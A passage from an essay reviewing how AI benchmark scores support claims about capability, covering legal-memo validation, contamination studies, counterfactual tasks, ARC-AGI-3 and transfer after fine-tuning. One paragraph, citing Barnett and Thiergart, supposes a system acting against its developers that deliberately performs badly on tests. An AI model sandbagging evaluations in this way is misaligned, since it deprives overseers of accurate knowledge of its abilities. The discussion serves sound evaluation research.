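Every row differs, so the firm needs further evidence before applying the benchmark result to its memos. Reynolds illustrates why with hypothetical figures. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant text, and lawyers who review drafts from a research application catch 99% of the invented citations. Both figures can be true without the reviewed memos being nearly always right. If the application overlooks a controlling case, a precedent that decides the question, on 20% of requests, and the lawyers do not search for missing cases, one memo in five is defective.

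Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (false or unfounded statements) because the tools looked up answers in trusted databases. A 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, cited by Reynolds, found that tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

A combined prediction can also fail when all five features match. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of its draft (defective or not), and Z the state of the final memo. To predict the memo from the score, an evaluator needs

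P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

To find the probability of the final result given the score, the evaluator multiplies the probability of each possible state of the draft, given the score, by the probability of the final result, given both that state and the score, and then adds the products. A study of lawyers' reviews may supply only P(Z | D), an average over all systems. The evaluator can safely use that average instead if the benchmark score adds no information about the review once the state of the draft is known.

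Reynolds worries that better systems may make errors that are harder to spot. In a made-up example, two systems each write 100 drafts. The system with the lower benchmark score produces 40 defective drafts, mostly with invented citations, and lawyers catch 39 of them. The higher-scoring system produces 10, mostly with missing cases, and lawyers catch six. Lawyers therefore catch 45 of the 50 defective drafts, or 90%. If we applied this average to each system, we would predict that lawyers miss four defective drafts from the lower-scoring system and one from the higher-scoring system, when they actually miss one and four.

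### A hypothetical law firm

Reynolds also works through a full example, with made-up results, to show what better evidence would look like. An employment-law group in Ontario is considering an application built on a model with a high score for legal reasoning. The application searches the firm's legal database and drafts a one-page memo, which a lawyer checks line by line. The firm wants to use it only when a lawyer asks whether a court would enforce a termination clause, or how much notice a dismissed employee can reasonably expect.

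The firm tests the application on 200 past requests of each kind. Before seeing any drafts, two lawyers list the authorities each memo must cite. The application then drafts every memo twice, the second time with similar but irrelevant cases near the top of its search results. A memo is defective if it omits a listed authority, if a cited passage does not support the claim attached to it, or if a cited source cannot be found.

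The firm decides in advance that it will accept a use if the 95% upper bound on the rate of defective final memos is below 3% and no citation to a nonexistent source gets through review. It will reject the use if the lower bound is above 3% or such a citation gets through. Otherwise, it will leave the question open.

| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective memos after review | Verdict |
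|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Accepted (upper bound 2.35%) |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Open (upper bound 3.11%) |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Rejected (lower bound 5.90%) |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Rejected (lower bound 8.41%) |

These results would support using the application for termination clauses, with the same model version, database and review procedure. They would not show whether the benchmark predicts defects, because the firm tested only one application. To find out, the firm would have to test several applications, with different benchmark scores, on the same requests. In Reynolds's terms, the local study *replaces* the argument from the benchmark, since the firm could have run the study without the benchmark.

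One objection is that Michael Kane's theory of validity, which asks for a separate argument for each use of a score, already covers all this. Kane wrote in 2013 that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. Reynolds accepts that Kane's theory has room for every assumption Reynolds lists, but replies that looking for the weakest link assumes the links already form a chain. In AI, a developer may run one study, a customer may run another, and a third person may combine them later, so someone first has to check whether the studies connect.

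The reply is fair, but it makes Reynolds's contribution mainly practical, and nobody has yet shown that the method improves decisions. He proposes comparing evaluators who use it with those who do not. He also admits that an evaluator can rescue a failed claim by narrowing it until it passes.

### What success and failure prove

Success on a task supports a stronger conclusion about a system's capabilities than failure does. Barnett and Thiergart argue that when a system completes a task, evaluators know for certain that it can do at least that much, which they call a *lower bound* on its capabilities. Failure does not establish an *upper bound*, because the same model might succeed with further training, a different prompt or a better harness.

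In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on finding and exploiting security flaws in software. A buffer overflow is an error in which a program writes more data than the allotted memory can hold. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model a new harness, and it exploited 71% of the overflows on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

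If a model fails on all 100 items drawn at random from a pool, its success rate on that pool is probably below 3% under the same conditions. This statistical upper bound may not hold for an attacker, who can change the conditions.

The lower bound is also limited to the task as the evaluators ran it. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another. Goodman's problem also applies here. A model that recites a memorised solution to a security problem has produced the solution, but it may not be able to find a new flaw.

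A model's failure on a task can also be evidence. Barnett and Thiergart accepted that evaluators could in principle rule out misuse of an existing model if they were better than any attacker at drawing out its abilities, but thought that evaluators in 2024 fell well short of this. They considered the problem harder still for a system that might act against its developers' wishes, since it could use abilities the evaluators had missed or deliberately do badly on the test.

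### Stating a theory of capability first

Whether a wrong answer shows a lack of ability or a mere slip depends partly on what the evaluator means by ability. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, want evaluators to state this before they interpret a score. They argue that most evaluators already rely on *classical test theory* without mentioning it. This theory treats a score φ as

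φ = θ + ε

where θ is the true score and ε is random error. The error averages zero and does not depend on θ, so evaluators can simply average the results over many items.

Jo and Wilson think this is unrealistic for AI systems, whose errors often depend on wording and settings. For item i, they propose

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

The term s(xᵢ) is the effect of the question's wording, and r(h) is the effect of settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. The term g(c) is the effect of the context, including the developer's hidden instructions, and the dots stand for other effects of this kind. Unlike random error, these effects do not average out when evaluators repeat the same test.

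Most benchmarks word each question in only one way. Evaluators then observe only the sum of θᵢ and the wording effect s(xᵢ), and repeated runs can't separate the two. Jo and Wilson therefore assume that the wording effect averages to zero over all the natural ways of asking a question, and they approximate that average by rewording the questions. Nobody can know the full range of natural wordings, so the zero average remains an assumption.

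Evaluators can also choose a different theory of ability. In item response theory, the probability of a correct answer is σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ), where θ now stands for the model's ability, bᵢ is the item's difficulty and aᵢ is how strongly success on the item depends on ability. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates because they succeeded on different items. A *cognitive diagnostic model* replaces the single ability with a list of skills. Solving 3 + 4 − 1 takes both addition and subtraction. A test-taker who has both skills may still make a mistake, and one who lacks them may guess correctly. A *Bayesian network* also allows some skills to depend on others.

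Jo and Wilson applied these four theories to seven small open models on eight tasks, using 20 wordings of each question. Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over the new wordings by up to 15 percentage points, in either direction. The choice of theory also affected the results. Under the diagnostic model, only weak social reasoning could explain poor film recommendations. The Bayesian network also included world knowledge, which could explain the same errors, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

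The experiment shows that a conclusion about a skill can depend on the evaluator's assumptions. It cannot show which theory is right, and Jo and Wilson do not claim that one is best. The choice of theory matters less when the goal is only to rank models, because classical test theory and item response theory generally gave the same order.

Jo and Wilson suggest that evaluators publish an "Evaluation Card" stating what a higher score means, what skills the tasks involve, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusions change under another theory. Developers may object that they need a quick number for comparing versions of a model, and that a rough one is enough if it tracks usefulness. Jo and Wilson accept that use, but are concerned that other people then repeat the number as evidence of general progress or safety.

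### How often benchmark papers supply the support

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark creators justify their claims. The team started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by a language model narrowed them to 522. A team of 29 experts then read these, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

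| What the paper or benchmark did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others on similar subjects | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used random sampling for at least some items | 17.1% |
| Used only random sampling | 7.0% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
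| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Among the papers that gave a definition, 47.8% defined something contested, such as harmlessness. Few benchmarks rely on random sampling alone, and 39.3% rely at least partly on convenience sampling, which means taking items that are easy to obtain. The simple confidence interval for 60 correct answers out of 100 therefore rarely applies as it stands. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it does with larger numbers.

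The share of papers with good evidence of validity is probably below 53.4%, since that figure includes papers that merely suggested their design came closer to what users want. The reviewers also had to use judgment, and their agreement on a sample of 46 papers that they reviewed twice was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released but did not publish at these conferences.

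Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- Define what the benchmark should measure.
- Keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
- Choose items that represent the whole task.
- Explain the limitations of any reused data.
- Check whether models have seen the items in training, and keep some items private.
- Report uncertainty and use statistical tests to compare models.
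- Analyse the errors that models make.
- Justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it should.

They apply this list to GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school arithmetic problems, and find the benchmark generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. But they think the inference from solving math problems to logical reasoning needs a clearer explanation. They also note that models score significantly lower on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the original problems were in the training data.

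## Experiments that change the task and keep the system

In these experiments, researchers test a trained model on the usual items and then on altered ones. They choose an alteration that should not matter to someone who has the ability. For example, a child who can work out how many bags a baker fills with 24 rolls can also do it for a butcher with 36 sausages. The model and its training stay the same, so neither can explain a difference between the two scores. If the model scores lower on the altered items, it may have depended on something the alteration removed, such as having seen the original problem.

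This reasoning works only if the altered items are as hard as the originals and the drop is larger than chance would produce. Both conditions are harder to establish as the alterations get bigger.

### New items of the same kind

The smallest alteration is to collect new items in the same way as the old ones, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did with the ImageNet photographs. To find the cause of the 11% to 14% drop, they split the change in the error rate into three parts:

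L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L is the share of wrong answers, S and S′ are the original and new test sets, and D and D′ are the wider pools of photographs they were drawn from. The first bracket is the effect of developers tuning their models on the original test set for years. The second is the difference between the two pools. The third is sampling error, which is too small to matter here.

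Recht and colleagues separated the first two by comparing many models. Newer models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. If tuning had inflated the original scores, newer models should have lost more, because their developers had tuned them for longer. This counts against tuning as the main cause, although Recht and colleagues note that they cannot exclude an effect that lowered every model's score by the same amount.

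They then looked at how people had chosen the photographs. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, saw grids of photographs and selected those showing a given object. The researchers built three test sets from one collection, based on the share of workers who had selected each photograph.

| How the researchers chose the photographs | Average share of workers who selected each one | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
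|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected it | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected for each object | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked the labels in all three sets, yet average accuracy varied by about 14 points, roughly as much as the newer neural networks in the study differed from one another. They concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder for the models. They may not have been harder for people, since in a small check on CIFAR-10, another image collection, average human accuracy hardly changed between the old images and the new ones that models found most difficult.

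With language models, the main suspicion is *contamination*, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested for it with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K without help from a language model. The team matched the problems to GSM8K in number of steps and size of answers, and discarded any problem on which a second person got a different answer.

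They also used human annotators to check that the new problems matched the old ones. Annotators asked to pick out the one new problem among five were right 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 new ones in the same time. The new problems were therefore no harder for people, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain any drop in models' scores.

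Some models scored as much as 8% lower on the new problems. Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models showed a drop, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or none. Zhang and colleagues then measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test problems. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This is good evidence that contamination explains part of the drop, though many models did not fit the pattern closely.

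Contamination did not account for all of the success on GSM8K either. The small model Phi-2 scored 6% lower on new problems, which could not have been in its training data, but still solved more than half of them.

Developers of the leading models may have removed the test problems from their training data, or these models may be good enough to solve such problems without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop, and they thought it unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone. Their argument is reasonable, but it rests on one model.

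On this test, the gap had closed for the strongest models by mid-2024. GSM1k is less useful for checking newer models, because the best models had already passed 95% on GSM8K, which leaves little room for a difference. The team also promised to release the new problems by June 2025, and once public, they could end up in training data as the old ones had.

### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables. They generated 50 versions of each problem, making 50 test sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models on them.

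They also made harder versions by adding clauses. One original problem asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call when the price per minute falls after ten minutes. In the hardest version, the price falls again after 25 minutes and the caller gets a discount if the bill is above $10. In another set, they added a remark that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

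| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

(The first three rows are for the versions tuned to follow instructions.)

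Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate steps from their training data rather than reason logically. The results for new names and numbers support this only weakly, at least for the strongest models. GPT-4o lost a tenth of a point, and o1-preview did slightly better with two extra clauses than without them.

The smaller differences may also be noise. With 100 problems, a score of 96% has a standard error of about two points, so o1-preview's loss of 3.3 points is within the usual 95% margin of error. Ivanova and colleagues similarly objected that the study's statistics treated the score on the original problems as exact, when it was itself a sample. Mirzadeh and colleagues disagree about the right test, but concede that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

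Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original problems than on the average new version. That would be very unlikely if each model's result were an independent coin toss. But all the models answered the same 100 problems, so if the original versions happened to have slightly easier numbers, nearly every model would have benefited. The new versions do have more three-digit answers. Arithmetic slips are probably not the main cause, however, since the two models the team checked could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

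Noise cannot explain the drop in accuracy from adding an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Putting eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark in the prompt helped some weaker models a lot and others hardly at all.

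The remark might also mislead people. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so some pupils would probably subtract the five as well. Mirzadeh and colleagues say they would not expect a change of names to confuse a schoolchild who understood the mathematics, but they report no scores for children. The loss also varied greatly between models. Compared with the versions that only had new names and numbers, the three small models in the table lost 56 to 60 points, GPT-4o lost 32 and o1-preview lost 15. By late 2024 the best models were much less easily misled than the small ones, though the remark still lowered their scores.

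### New rules

A larger change keeps the procedure but alters the rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) define a task as a function f_w that turns an input x into an output under a set of conditions w. Most tests change only x and keep w at its usual setting. The paper changes w in 11 tasks. For example, models had to say what a program would do in a made-up version of Python that counts from one instead of zero, or judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

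The clearest example is addition. People normally write numbers in base 10, where a column carries at ten. In base 9 it carries at nine, so 27 + 62 = 100. In the first column, 7 plus 2 makes nine, which leaves 0 and carries 1. In the second, 2 plus 6 plus the carried 1 makes nine again. Anyone who understands carrying can do this, though perhaps slowly.

A model might fail because it did not understand the instruction. To check for this, the researchers added an easier question that depends on the same rule, such as which number comes after 8 in base 9. The table gives GPT-4's percentage scores for adding two-digit numbers.

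| Base | Easier check question | Addition, direct answer | Addition, step by step | Step by step, with 16 solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 usually understood the new rule but often failed to apply it, and the same was true on other tasks. Working step by step, it correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of ordinary Python programs but 24.8% of programs that numbered positions from one instead of zero. It passed an easier check on the new numbering rule 90.9% of the time.

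GPT-4 did far better in base 8 than in base 9, although base 9 is closer to base 10. Someone extrapolating from base 10 by mathematical similarity would have predicted the opposite. Wu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did better in base 8 because bases 8 and 16 are more common in training text. Directions on a map gave a similar result. GPT-4 placed objects correctly in 98% of cases on a normal map, 71% when north and south were swapped, and 9% when the whole map was turned upside down. Wu and colleagues note that the vertical axis runs downwards in some drawing software, so the swapped version may have been familiar.

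Several things weaken the conclusion that GPT-4 could not really add. Its score in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4% when it was given 16 solved examples, so the way the researchers asked accounted for much of the original gap. The altered task may also be harder, since sums in base 9 have more digits on average. Wu and colleagues doubt that there is an objective measure of difficulty. They suppose that people would also do worse when short of time but would manage with enough time. That is plausible, but they did not test any people.

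GPT-4 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, and models that did well under the usual rules mostly did well under the new ones too. Wu and colleagues therefore treat reasoning and recitation as things that can occur together in different proportions. They tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so the scores don't show how well a current model adds in base 9.

### Defining a concept and using it

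A test can also keep the concept the same and change what the model has to do with it. A teacher usually assumes that a student who can explain what a haiku is can also recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines when the same assumption is safe to make about a language model.

An *interpretation* of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant text as a valid or an invalid example. The correct interpretation is f*. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can reveal the mistake. A *keystone* set is a minimal set of questions that only someone with the correct interpretation would answer without a mistake.

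Exams for people work because they contain such questions. They would work equally well for models if models misunderstood concepts only in the ways that people do. But a model that misunderstands a concept in some other way can still answer every question in the keystone set correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

They looked for such cases by asking seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested each model in three other ways on the concepts it had defined correctly.

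| What the model had to do | Reported failure rate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | Wrong about 28% of the time, when guessing would be wrong 50% of the time |
| Write an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 | Wrong 40% of the time |
| Edit a text so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | Wrong 40% of the time |

The first rate looks different because the researchers doubled it, so that a rate of 1 would correspond to guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that did not follow it, and then recognised that its words did not rhyme.

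A second experiment needed no human marking. A model that had answered a benchmark question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them, and then graded its own answers in a separate conversation. In some cases the researchers told it to write a slightly wrong answer, so that a model could not pass by approving everything. The grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time, or 0.62 on the doubled scale. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own mistakes. But a careless slip or a badly written question can also produce an unexpected grade when the model understands the concept.

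*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition does not prove understanding in people either. It also complains that the study has no human scores for comparison and that the doubled rates make the results look worse. The last complaint is partly mistaken, because the post halves the rates for all three tasks in the table above, while according to Mancoridis and colleagues only the first needed halving.

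The missing human scores are a more serious problem. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure this. The critic also expects people to fail less often than the models did. The comparison with people matters less to someone deciding whether to use a model, because a correct definition from one of these models was poor evidence that it could apply the concept, whatever caused the errors.

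Changing the format can also hide an ability, as it did in Hu and Frank's grammar test. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether the test-taker can track what someone wrongly believes. A model trained only to continue text may be unable to answer in the required form even when it assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to the alternatives.

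### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI tests are the most recent example of a large change in format. The first version consists of Chollet's ARC puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The second version kept this format but used harder puzzles. The third replaced the puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win.

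The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, published the first results for the new games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The table also includes later results from the foundation's pages on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's score on the first version comes from OpenAI instead.

| Model | First version (grid puzzles) | Third version (interactive games) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 0.37% (preview version, March 2026) |
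| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 30.16% (July 2026) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 62.7% (September 2026) |

All three models scored almost the same on the grid puzzles, but their game scores ranged from almost nothing to well over half. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the puzzle scores, partly because scores near 100% cannot separate strong models. But Gemini's score of 98% had also seemed to show that it could work out unfamiliar rules, and this did not help it when it had to find the rules by acting.

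The usual objection about people is weaker here because people solved every game, though this doesn't show that any one person would solve them all. It is hard to tell from a low score which ability a model lacked, because the games require exploration, memory and planning over many moves as well as working out rules. Scores also depend on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher with a harness that managed its memory differently.

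The scores rose from 0.37% in March to 62.7% in September, so the March result was not a lasting limit of language models. But the rise doesn't show that Gemini had the ability all along, since the later scores belong to other models. Their developers may have made them better at unfamiliar problems in general, or may have trained them on similar games after the new format became known. The scores alone fit both explanations, which lead to different predictions about how the same models would do in a fourth format.

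## Experiments that train a system on one task and test it on others

Outsiders cannot tell why GPT-6 Astra did so much better than earlier models on the ARC-AGI games, because they did not control its training. Researchers who train a model themselves can better identify what caused an improvement. They take an existing model, train it further on one kind of problem, such as mathematics, and test it before and after on other kinds, such as programming. If the programming score rises by more than chance would explain, the mathematics training probably caused the improvement. The effect of learning one task on performance at another is called *transfer*, and it is negative if performance falls.

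### Near and far transfer

Psychologists have done such experiments on people for more than a century. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, then tested them on other sizes and shapes, where the practice helped much less. They concluded that practising one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements. Psychologists now call it *near transfer* when the new task closely resembles the practised one, and *far transfer* when it does not. A child who practises adding two-digit numbers and gets better at adding three-digit numbers shows near transfer. If the practice also improved the child's chess, that would be far transfer.

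Researchers have no agreed unit for how "near" or "far" transfer is. In 2002 Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued that researchers disagreed about far transfer partly because they meant different things by "far". They listed nine dimensions on which a test can differ from the training, including the subject, the place, the time that has passed and whether people answer in speech or writing. After an arithmetic lesson, doing the same sum in a shop a year later is near in subject but far in time and place. A geometry problem in the same lesson is the reverse, and nobody has a rule for weighing these differences against each other.

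With a machine, it is not even clear which dimensions matter, as GPT-4's better sums in base 8 than in base 9 showed.

### Two ways to train a model further

Developers first train a language model on a large, general collection of text. This stage, called *pretraining*, produces a *base model*. Developers can then train the model further in two main ways, which have different effects on its performance on other tasks.

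In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers train a model on problems with finished solutions, often written by a stronger model. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each successive token of those solutions. In the problem about the baker with 24 rolls, the model learns to reproduce a text such as "24 divided by 4 is 6, so she fills six bags".

In the form of *reinforcement learning* (RL) used in these studies, developers supply only the problem and the correct answer. The model writes several solutions, and a program checks the final answers. If the correct answer is six bags and five of 16 attempts reach it, training makes solutions like those five more likely and the others less likely. The model therefore learns from its own text and does not have to copy another model's style.

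### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base both ways on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions, and the team kept only those with correct final answers. The table gives percentage scores on some of the 12 benchmarks they used.

| Benchmark | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
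|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

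Both methods raised the mathematics score by about 40 points. The copy trained with RL also improved on every other benchmark in the table, while the copy trained with SFT improved on science and planning but got worse on the rest.

To summarise such results, Huan and colleagues defined a *Transferability Index*. They sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, other reasoning tasks and tasks that need little reasoning, with four in each group. For a group g, the average relative gain is

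ΔR_g = (1/n_g) Σ (R_after − R_before) / R_before

where R is the score on one benchmark and n_g is the number of benchmarks in the group. The index compares this with the gain in mathematics:

TI_g = 100 × ΔR_g / ΔR_math

The model trained with RL had relative gains of 328%, 309%, 45% and 21% on the four mathematics benchmarks, an average of 176%. Its gains on the four tasks that need little reasoning were 182%, 9%, 1% and 14%, an average of 51.6%. The index is therefore 100 × 51.6 / 176, or about 29. Any value above zero counts as positive transfer.

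The 182% comes from CoQA alone, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without CoQA the index would be about 5. Relative gains make improvements from a low starting score look very large. The index also divides by the gain in mathematics, so a model that learned little mathematics can get an extreme value. A second SFT copy, trained on solutions with less written-out reasoning, lost less than the copy in the table on tasks that need little reasoning, but its index was −250 rather than −41 because it gained much less in mathematics. The individual scores are therefore a safer guide than the index.

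It is also unclear from the scores what the SFT copy lost. HaluEval questions require a "yes" or "no", so random answers would be right about half the time. A score of 2.3% suggests that the model usually failed to answer in the required form. When the researchers requested a resignation email, the copy trained with RL wrote one, while the SFT copy wrote more than 3,000 repetitive tokens about how to interpret the request. It had apparently learned to deliberate at length regardless of the question. This failure of performance may leave the model's competence intact, but that distinction matters little to a user who needs the email.

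Huan and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to how much each one changes the model. They used KL divergence to measure how far training shifted the probabilities a model gave to tokens, with zero meaning no change. On IFEval it was 0.283 for the second SFT copy and 0.019 for the copy trained with RL. But the two methods' settings also differed, with a learning rate 50 times higher for SFT, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference comes from copying another model's solutions.

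The team also tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models for which they list the index had a negative value, while five of six RL models had a positive one. This comparison is also confounded, because seven of the nine SFT models started from versions that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions, while all the RL models started from base models. Before the mathematics training, for example, the tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.0% on IFEval and the base version 47.4%, so the tuned version's score had further to fall. The choice of starting model cannot explain the whole difference, because the two SFT models that started from base models also had negative values.

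Huan and colleagues conclude that most models good at mathematics fail to transfer their gains, but their figures support a narrower claim. On other reasoning tasks, such as science and programming, eight of the nine models trained with supervised fine-tuning and all six trained with reinforcement learning had a positive transfer index.

### Training on one of six domains

Experiments can also test transfer from domains other than mathematics. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six domains. For their transfer experiment, they drew 3,000 problems from each domain. They trained each copy of Qwen2.5 on a single domain, using only RL, and tested it on 13 tasks from all six. They used two sizes of the base model, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the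 numbers that training adjusts).

| Domain | Typical problem | Gain from training on other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem | Clear, but smaller on the hardest test |
| Code | Write a program that passes a set of tests | Clear, but smaller on the hardest test |
| Science | Answer a university-level question | Clear |
| Logic | Work out the rule in an ARC puzzle | Little |
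| Simulation | Predict a program's output without running it | Little |
| Tables | Answer a question from one or more tables | Little |

Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that mathematics, code and science are common in Qwen's pretraining text, while logic, simulation and tables are rare. On this view, the model already has much of the skill needed for the first three, and RL on almost any reasoning problem brings it out. For the other three, the model would have to acquire the skill by training on problems of that kind. Other researchers have found that even meaningless rewards can raise some models' mathematics scores, which fits this explanation.

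They call this a hypothesis, and they did not measure how much of each domain the pretraining text contained. Difficulty could also explain part of the pattern. Within mathematics and code, training on other domains helped much less on the hardest tests, and the tasks with almost no gain, such as the ARC puzzles, were those on which the base model scored lowest. Testing a logic task that is easy but rare in pretraining text would help to separate the two explanations.

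Answer formats may also have contributed. The researchers tried to limit this by training each copy until its scores stopped rising and by repeating the experiment with the larger model, which follows instructions better. But a copy trained on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house, also practises the required answer format. The team later trained a 7-billion-parameter model on all six domains, and it scored 39% on new zebra puzzles. Three models that other teams had trained mostly on mathematics or science scored 1% or less. The test gives partial credit, and even a randomly filled grid would usually have some correct entries, so the near-zero scores probably include many answers in the wrong format.

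### An attempt to reconcile the findings

In the first study, RL on mathematics improved almost everything, but in the second, RL on outside domains did little for half of the subjects. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that both patterns can come from the same process.

Researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT with reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan's collection, then tested both on 18 benchmarks, 14 of them outside mathematics. Of those 14, Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14, so whether one model improved on a benchmark was a poor predictor of whether the other did.

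SFT did more damage, as in Huan's experiment. Qwen got worse on ten of the 14 benchmarks and Gemma on all of them.

Qwen and Gemma differ in their stage of training as well as in who made them, which weakens the comparison. Qwen was a base model, while Google had already tuned Gemma to follow instructions (the "IT" in its name). Gemma also gained at most 4.4 points on any mathematics benchmark, so there was little improvement to transfer.

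To explain the results, Cheng, Huang and colleagues divide the solving of a problem into two steps. The model first picks a strategy z for problem x and then writes an answer y:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

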